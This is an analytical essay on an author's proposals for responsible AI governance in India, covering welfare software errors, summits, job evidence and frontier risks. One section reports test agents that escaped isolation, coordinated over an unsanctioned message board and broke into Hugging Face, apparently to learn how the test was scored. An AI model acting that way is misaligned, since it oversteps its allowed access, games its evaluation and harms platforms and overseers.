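Of the other two dashboards, one lets people without technical training test a model's predictions on real data, and the other marks the parts of a retinal scan that influenced a diagnosis, using a method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM estimates how strongly each visual pattern the model has detected affects the diagnosis, then colours the areas where the influential patterns appear. *EYE-DEX* (2025) describes these heat maps as a response to doctors' distrust of systems whose workings they can't see. A heat map can help a doctor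 notice that a model has relied on a smudge at the edge of the scan, but the diagnosis can still be wrong when the map highlights the right blood vessel.

In the lecture notes *Responsible AI by Design*, Rudzicz (2025) distinguishes faithful explanations, which reflect what the model did, from plausible ones, which only sound convincing. Even a faithful explanation gives the person no remedy. "Your husband owns a car" is a clear reason, and Bee's family could see at once that it was false, but they needed an official who was required to listen and could restore the card.

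Elias said the dashboards let users and regulators question AI and "correct" it. They may well help people ask better questions, but only someone with authority over a system can correct it. European data protection law connects questioning with correction. Pendyala (2024) quotes a passage that pairs an explanation of an automated decision with the chance "to challenge the decision". Courts use that passage only to interpret the law, but a binding article gives people the right to contest many fully automated decisions.

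### The workshops at Chintapalli and what participants gained

Elias said his strongest insights came from communities that discussions of AI usually leave out. In Chintapalli, a tribal area in the Eastern Ghats, his programme held workshops in Telugu with 56 tribal women, many of whom had never used an AI tool. The women used storytelling, pictures and guided use of ChatGPT to map concerns such as unemployment, safety and healthcare, and explored how AI might help small businesses selling herbal medicine, food and crafts.

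He called the result a "tech transformation" and said the workshops proved that responsible AI begins with trust. His talk is the only available account of them, and in it he did not report whether any of the women still used the tools a month later, earned more, or had the phone and connection needed to use the tools. He also called communities "co-creators", but he described the women using a finished American product and gave no example of anything they changed in it.

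The evidence for the whole programme has the same problem. Mozilla's 2024 announcement gives the programme's reach as more than 15,000 students worldwide. But Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla’s Responsible Computing Challenge opens applications in India* had already given that figure for the United States and Kenya before any Indian university had a grant, so the figure is no evidence of the programme's reach in India. The programme held a student feedback session at a conference in Kerala, but Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible computing for sustainable futures* reports none of the students' answers.

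The published record shows that the programme gave grants and that students built things, but not whether the students learned to make better decisions or whether any community is better off. A modest evaluation could test students before and after a course, compare them with students who didn't take it, and check a year later whether their projects still have users.

### Voluntary tools or legal duties

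Elias leans towards voluntary tools and education, and doesn't argue that any of his proposed tools should be compulsory. In the OECD essay he writes of pathways that agencies "can adopt", small pilots and cooperation between countries. He is also open to regulation. He asks for support for countries writing their first AI rules, and his Stimson case study, which wrongly credited India with mandatory bias audits, suggests that he would welcome such audits.

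Practical reasons support his approach. Marlon Avalos, a Costa Rican official who spoke before him at the forum, said many countries lack the tools and institutions to turn principles into action. A law requiring audits achieves little if nobody knows how to do them. An early law might also set the wrong threshold, such as the 90% accuracy rule in the grain example.

The case against a voluntary approach is that the agencies most in need of checking may have the least reason to volunteer. A department that wants to report savings from cancelled cards gains nothing by looking for families whose cards it cancelled by mistake. Joshi wanted transparency and accountability written into law so that citizens and watchdogs could find faulty systems and hold agencies responsible. BehanBox's *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026) also argues that India's light-touch policy puts the market first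 and avoids governance that involves the whole of society. *India's AI Governance Landscape* (Mehrotra and Hladikova, 2026), which draws on interviews with influential people in Indian AI policy, concludes that critical gaps remain in how the country handles algorithmic fairness.

The Telangana case supports the critics' argument. Officials there could have overridden the software when families complained, but the large-scale recheck came only after a court order. Elias's checklists and override guidance would be a good basis for a legal duty, but without one, agencies could ignore them. Education is an even less direct remedy, since a well-taught engineer may have no say in what a welfare department buys.

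India's social audits already combine legal force with the community involvement Elias values. An activist interviewed by the AI Now Institute described how they began as public hearings where people, many of whom had never been to school, listened to official records and pointed out errors. The law later recognised these audits. CivicDataLab, an Indian group, proposes something similar for automated systems, with citizens taking part from the first consultation to later assessments. At such a hearing in Hyderabad, neighbours could have told officials that Syed Ali pulled a rickshaw and had no car.

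## Who sets AI norms and which risks come first

Elias wants poorer countries to have a say in international AI policy. In *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, he asks the New Delhi summit to let them "set priorities rather than simply respond to frameworks developed elsewhere". His reason is that frameworks from rich countries often rest on idealised assumptions about money, data and regulators.

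Suppose an international standard requires an independent laboratory to test every medical AI system before a hospital uses it. In Germany, this would add a fee and a delay, but hospitals in a country without such a laboratory would have to go without the system or ignore the standard. A delegate from that country could have asked for a shared regional laboratory while the standard was still a draft.

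Elias expects India's work to complement that of existing institutions such as the OECD and UNESCO, which he doesn't want to replace. He wants countries to share tools, datasets and ways of governing AI so that fewer remain "passive consumers".

### Why Elias thinks India should lead

He gives three main reasons: India's many languages, its digital public infrastructure and its experience of running technology for a billion people. He also counts India's problems with privacy and exclusion as useful experience, which is reasonable as long as India reports its failures honestly. A government that copied Telangana's record-matching system after hearing only about the savings would not learn from the system's problems.

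Elias's own objection to the term "Global South" weakens the case for Indian leadership. He complains that the term, which became popular in the late 1960s for post-colonial economies, "often flattens diverse countries into a single broad category". India has a huge market, a large software industry and a government that rents out tens of thousands of AI processors at a subsidised price, while Malawi has nothing comparable to bargain with. A Malawian ministry that adopts an Indian procurement template is still using a framework from elsewhere.

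His argument therefore gives every country a reason to want a say in AI norms, but it doesn't entitle India to speak for the others. Much of his wording is consistent with this. For example, he calls India "well positioned to help shape" the next phase of AI, which is a smaller claim than saying it represents half the world.

India was also less of an outsider than his account suggests. It signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. The complaint about responding to other people's frameworks applies better to smaller countries.

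A country can set its own priorities and still benefit from borrowing a foreign framework, provided it is free to leave out the parts that don't fit. India's government now says the country may need a dedicated AI law. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, recommends that India adopt the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, in which duties grow with the danger of a use, and learn from Europe's mistakes. The idea is not new to India, since NITI Aayog proposed regulation in proportion to risk in 2021.

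### The power of AI companies in *The New Divide*

Companies set norms too, and their power is a main subject of Elias's book. An early catalogue entry from Siyahi gave the subtitle as "AI, Ethics, and Global Inequities", but the published subtitle is "Power, Control & the Cost of AI". The publisher's description lists mass job losses, deepening bias, power concentrated in a few technology companies and serious environmental harm. It says in one sentence that regulation is imperative and that "we need guidelines now". Regulation and guidelines are different demands, and India has had guidelines since 2025.

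Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can reason and solve problems at a human level in many fields. In the extract in ThePrint, Elias points out that the term has no agreed definition or benchmark, so companies can stretch it to attract capital, present AI as a contest between nations or make regulation seem urgent. He argues that the more important change has already begun, with companies renting out "intelligence-as-a-service" and charging for it by the token, a small piece of text.

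An Indian clinic that builds its records system on a rented AI model has to accept the provider's prices, its list of forbidden uses and its decision to retire the model. India's parliament has no say in these matters unless it legislates. This dependence is a better argument for the digital sovereignty Elias calls for than his general remarks about India's strengths.

Elias's scepticism about AGI is less convincing. He compares confident predictions of its arrival with cold fusion, a supposed source of limitless energy that chemists announced in 1989 but other laboratories could not reproduce. But anyone with a subscription can reproduce much of what AI models do, and their abilities have kept growing even without an agreed definition of AGI. A company's financial interest in a prediction is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Elias also notes that forecasts of AGI vary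 wildly, which is a reason to prepare for the early dates as well as the late ones.

### The job figures and better evidence

According to Siyahi's description of the book, AI and automation have eliminated 1.7 million jobs since 2000, and 375 million more could disappear by 2030. The agency gives no source for either number, but both match well-known estimates of other things.

The smaller number matches Oxford Economics' estimate of manufacturing jobs lost to industrial robots, in *How Robots Change the World* (2019). Most of those robots weld, lift and assemble, and have little to do with the AI in the book. The larger number is almost certainly from McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which estimated that between 75 million and 375 million workers might have to switch occupational categories by 2030. A bookkeeper who retrains as a nurse would count towards that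 total, even though she still has a job. McKinsey also thought that new jobs could make up for the lost ones, given enough growth and investment.

Siyahi's text therefore gives only the top of a range and describes changes of occupation as lost jobs. The mistake may be the agency's, since neither number appears in the extract in ThePrint.

*Growth Without Work* (Elias, 2026), an analysis for the news site Rest of World, begins by describing how India became the world's centre for medical transcription around 2000. A surgeon in Boston could dictate notes before bed and wake to find that someone in Bengaluru had typed them up. The example is well chosen because software can now turn speech into text in seconds, which removes the advantage of both cheap labour and the time difference.

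The evidence on jobs is mixed, partly because India differs from many other poor countries. Roy reports a World Bank finding that generative AI could automate over three times as large a share of jobs in rich countries as in poorer ones (*AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, 2026). Demombynes also expects the disruption to come more slowly in many poorer countries (*AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*). Even in the United States, Anthropic's Peter McCrory saw no significant impact on the labour market by mid-2026 (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, 2026).

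India, however, sells the kind of work that AI can do. The Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, lists call centres and back-office work among the first areas where AI is making inroads. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) projects that India's technology sector could lose 1.5 million jobs or gain up to 4 million by 2031, depending on what the country does now. The loss would be only about 0.3% of a national workforce of more than 500 million, but it would hit some of the best-paid work open to Indian graduates.

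The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who now works on AI safety, goes further in *Six takes on AI and global development* (2026), declaring growth through exported services "dead". He adds that it was an overrated path for most countries. He also says his opinions on the subject are "worth very little".

The book also retells the story of the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Modern AI has hidden workers too. *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World* (Hanney and Kim, 2026) describes the Kenyans who sorted hate speech and descriptions of sexual abuse for around $1.35 an hour so that ChatGPT could learn to recognise such material. These workers may have helped to automate the kind of service job that Kenya hoped to export. Hanney and Kim also raise the still open question of how much displacement has begun in developing countries. Elias's worry is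 plausible for India's service exporters, but the case for mass job losses across the Global South is much weaker.

### Whether existential risk dominated the summits

Elias wants governments to put AI's present harms first. These are job losses, energy use, misinformation, digital exclusion and the strain on public bodies that must oversee algorithms without the means to do so. He contrasts them with frontier risks, which are severe dangers from the most capable AI systems, including large-scale misuse and loss of human control. The most extreme is existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.

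Elias wants research on frontier risks to continue, but it is unclear how he would rank them against present harms. In one passage of the OECD essay he asks for "equal weight" for present harms, which is the easier position to defend, but a later heading is "Everyday impact before frontier risks".

Elias says narratives of existential risk "dominate many international forums". That complaint was fair about the first summit but less fair about the later ones.

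| Summit | Date | Main subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris | February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, without the US or UK |
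| New Delhi | February 2026 | Development, access and practical use | Voluntary declaration |

Even the Bletchley declaration mentioned bias and privacy. By the Paris summit, the people complaining of neglect were those worried about frontier risks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a missed opportunity. Elias credits Paris with moving the conversation towards implementation. So the change of emphasis he wanted from New Delhi had begun a year earlier, at a summit India co-chaired.

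In ranking energy use as a risk, Elias argues that the burden of AI's energy demand falls disproportionately on the Global South, where many countries already have fragile grids, heatwaves and droughts, but he gives no figures and combines two effects. Emissions from a data centre in Virginia warm the whole planet, and hot, poor countries are badly placed to cope. The strain on the grid, however, falls on the place that hosts the data centre. Elias also wants fairer access to computing power, and if India gets it by building its own data centres, more of that strain will fall on India. At the New Delhi summit, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani each announced plans to invest around $100 billion, largely in data centres and the energy to run them.

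### How the 2026 incidents affect his ranking

In an essay he wrote before the New Delhi summit, Elias contrasts the risks people actually face with those "imagined at the far horizon". Later in 2026, one of the imagined risks happened on a small scale.

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposedly isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

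This was a real loss of control, so that category of risk as a whole is no longer hypothetical. It was also far from an existential catastrophe, and it doesn't show how likely one is. But it is relevant to work Elias cares about, because AI4Bharat, the Indian project whose open language models he praises, distributes them through Hugging Face. A break-in that tampered with models there could affect a translation tool in an Indian clinic even if nobody in India had ever used an OpenAI agent.

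Large-scale misuse has also become less remote. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

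Such abilities are dangerous for India partly because of the systems Elias admires. Hundreds of millions of people pay through UPI and prove who they are through Aadhaar. If an attacker shut down UPI for a week, a street vendor who takes most payments by phone could lose most of a week's income. Poorer countries also tend to have fewer security specialists to repair the damage from an attack, and their hospitals tend to be less able to cope if someone used AI to help create a disease. Much of the harm from frontier AI could therefore fall on these countries, even if the risks originate in Californian companies.

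Elias could reply that governments should rank risks partly by what they can do about them. A state official in Telangana can restore a family's food card this week, but has no influence over how OpenAI isolates its agents. The official may also have only one budget for oversight, so money spent on studying superhuman AI would not go to home visits. Work on present harms can also prepare a country for larger ones, because a government that has learned to collect reports of faulty welfare software, investigate them and suspend a system has much of what it would need in an AI emergency.

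This is a strong reply for a welfare department. It is weaker for the national agencies that protect banks, power grids and payment systems, and weaker still for a summit, where smaller governments can join others to put more pressure on AI companies than they could alone. Frontier risk is itself a good example of Elias's complaint about who makes the rules. Anthropic gave Mythos to organisations of its choice so that they could secure their software first, which meant that a private American company was deciding who would get early protection, however sensible its choices were.

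Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), an opinion piece, urges the Indian government to shape AI safety in a way that benefits the country and sets an example of inclusive governance for emerging economies. This position keeps Elias's demand for a say in setting AI norms without giving frontier risks lower priority.

### What the New Delhi summit produced

Elias wanted delegates to bring "evidence, not statements of intent". He asked for clear baselines and measures such as diagnostic accuracy, crop yields and the time it takes to process a benefit.

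More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration, which is voluntary. This was a diplomatic success for India, since the United States had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

| Elias's hope | Closest result | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of what works | A platform for sharing successful uses of AI | A duty to report failures or measure against a baseline |
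| Auditing and safety testing | A "Trusted AI Commons" of tools, benchmarks and good practice | A duty to use them |
| AI in more languages | Company commitments to improve multilingual evaluation | Required scores or penalties |
| Energy efficiency | Voluntary principles for efficient AI | Limits on energy use |
| Fairer access to computing power | A voluntary charter on spreading AI resources | Guaranteed access for poorer countries |

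The commitment on languages is the most useful of these for his argument. Indian and foreign AI companies agreed to strengthen tests of how well their models work in different languages and settings. If they publish results for Santali and Bodo, speakers will be able to see how badly a model works in their language. The companies also agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, which could help answer the open question about jobs.

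The platform for successful uses is flawed because governments choose which successes to list. Telangana, for example, could have submitted Samagra Vedika as a success because it saved money. Elias asked for transparent evaluation because other countries would learn little from such a list about what went wrong.

The summit fell short of his standard because governments mostly offered the statements of intent he had warned against, though the new platforms could still produce evidence if countries use them. People concerned about frontier risks also had reason to be disappointed, because the declaration covers safety in general terms and contains little about loss of control.

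### Who speaks for people within a country

A larger objection is that Elias tends to treat countries as the speakers. When India's government sets priorities at a summit, it represents both Bismillah Bee and the official who cancelled her food card, and their interests conflict. The AI Now Institute had already argued in 2024 that talk of ethical AI lets the government claim moral leadership abroad while it gains control at home.

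For example, before the 2001 United Nations conference against racism in Durban, Dalit activists campaigned to put caste discrimination on the agenda. The Indian government opposed them, arguing that caste was not a form of race and was an internal matter. A rule that let each country set its own priorities would have favoured the government. The activists wanted an international norm because they could not get enough protection at home.

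Elias partly answers this by asking for "a wide range of voices" at the summit, warning about risks to marginalised communities and holding workshops with people whom policymakers rarely consult. He also praises India for "openly confronting the tensions" in its digital systems, but India's record is weaker than his praise suggests. Telangana, for example, rechecked its food cards under a court order.

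His argument also needs a way for people inside each country to challenge the government that represents them. In 2001, for example, Dalit activists had to fight their own government to get caste discussed. Pattanaik's proposed AI law would meet part of this need by holding the Indian state to the same standard as business. Summit organisers could also give groups such as Dalit organisations and welfare claimants their own seats, separate from their government's delegation.
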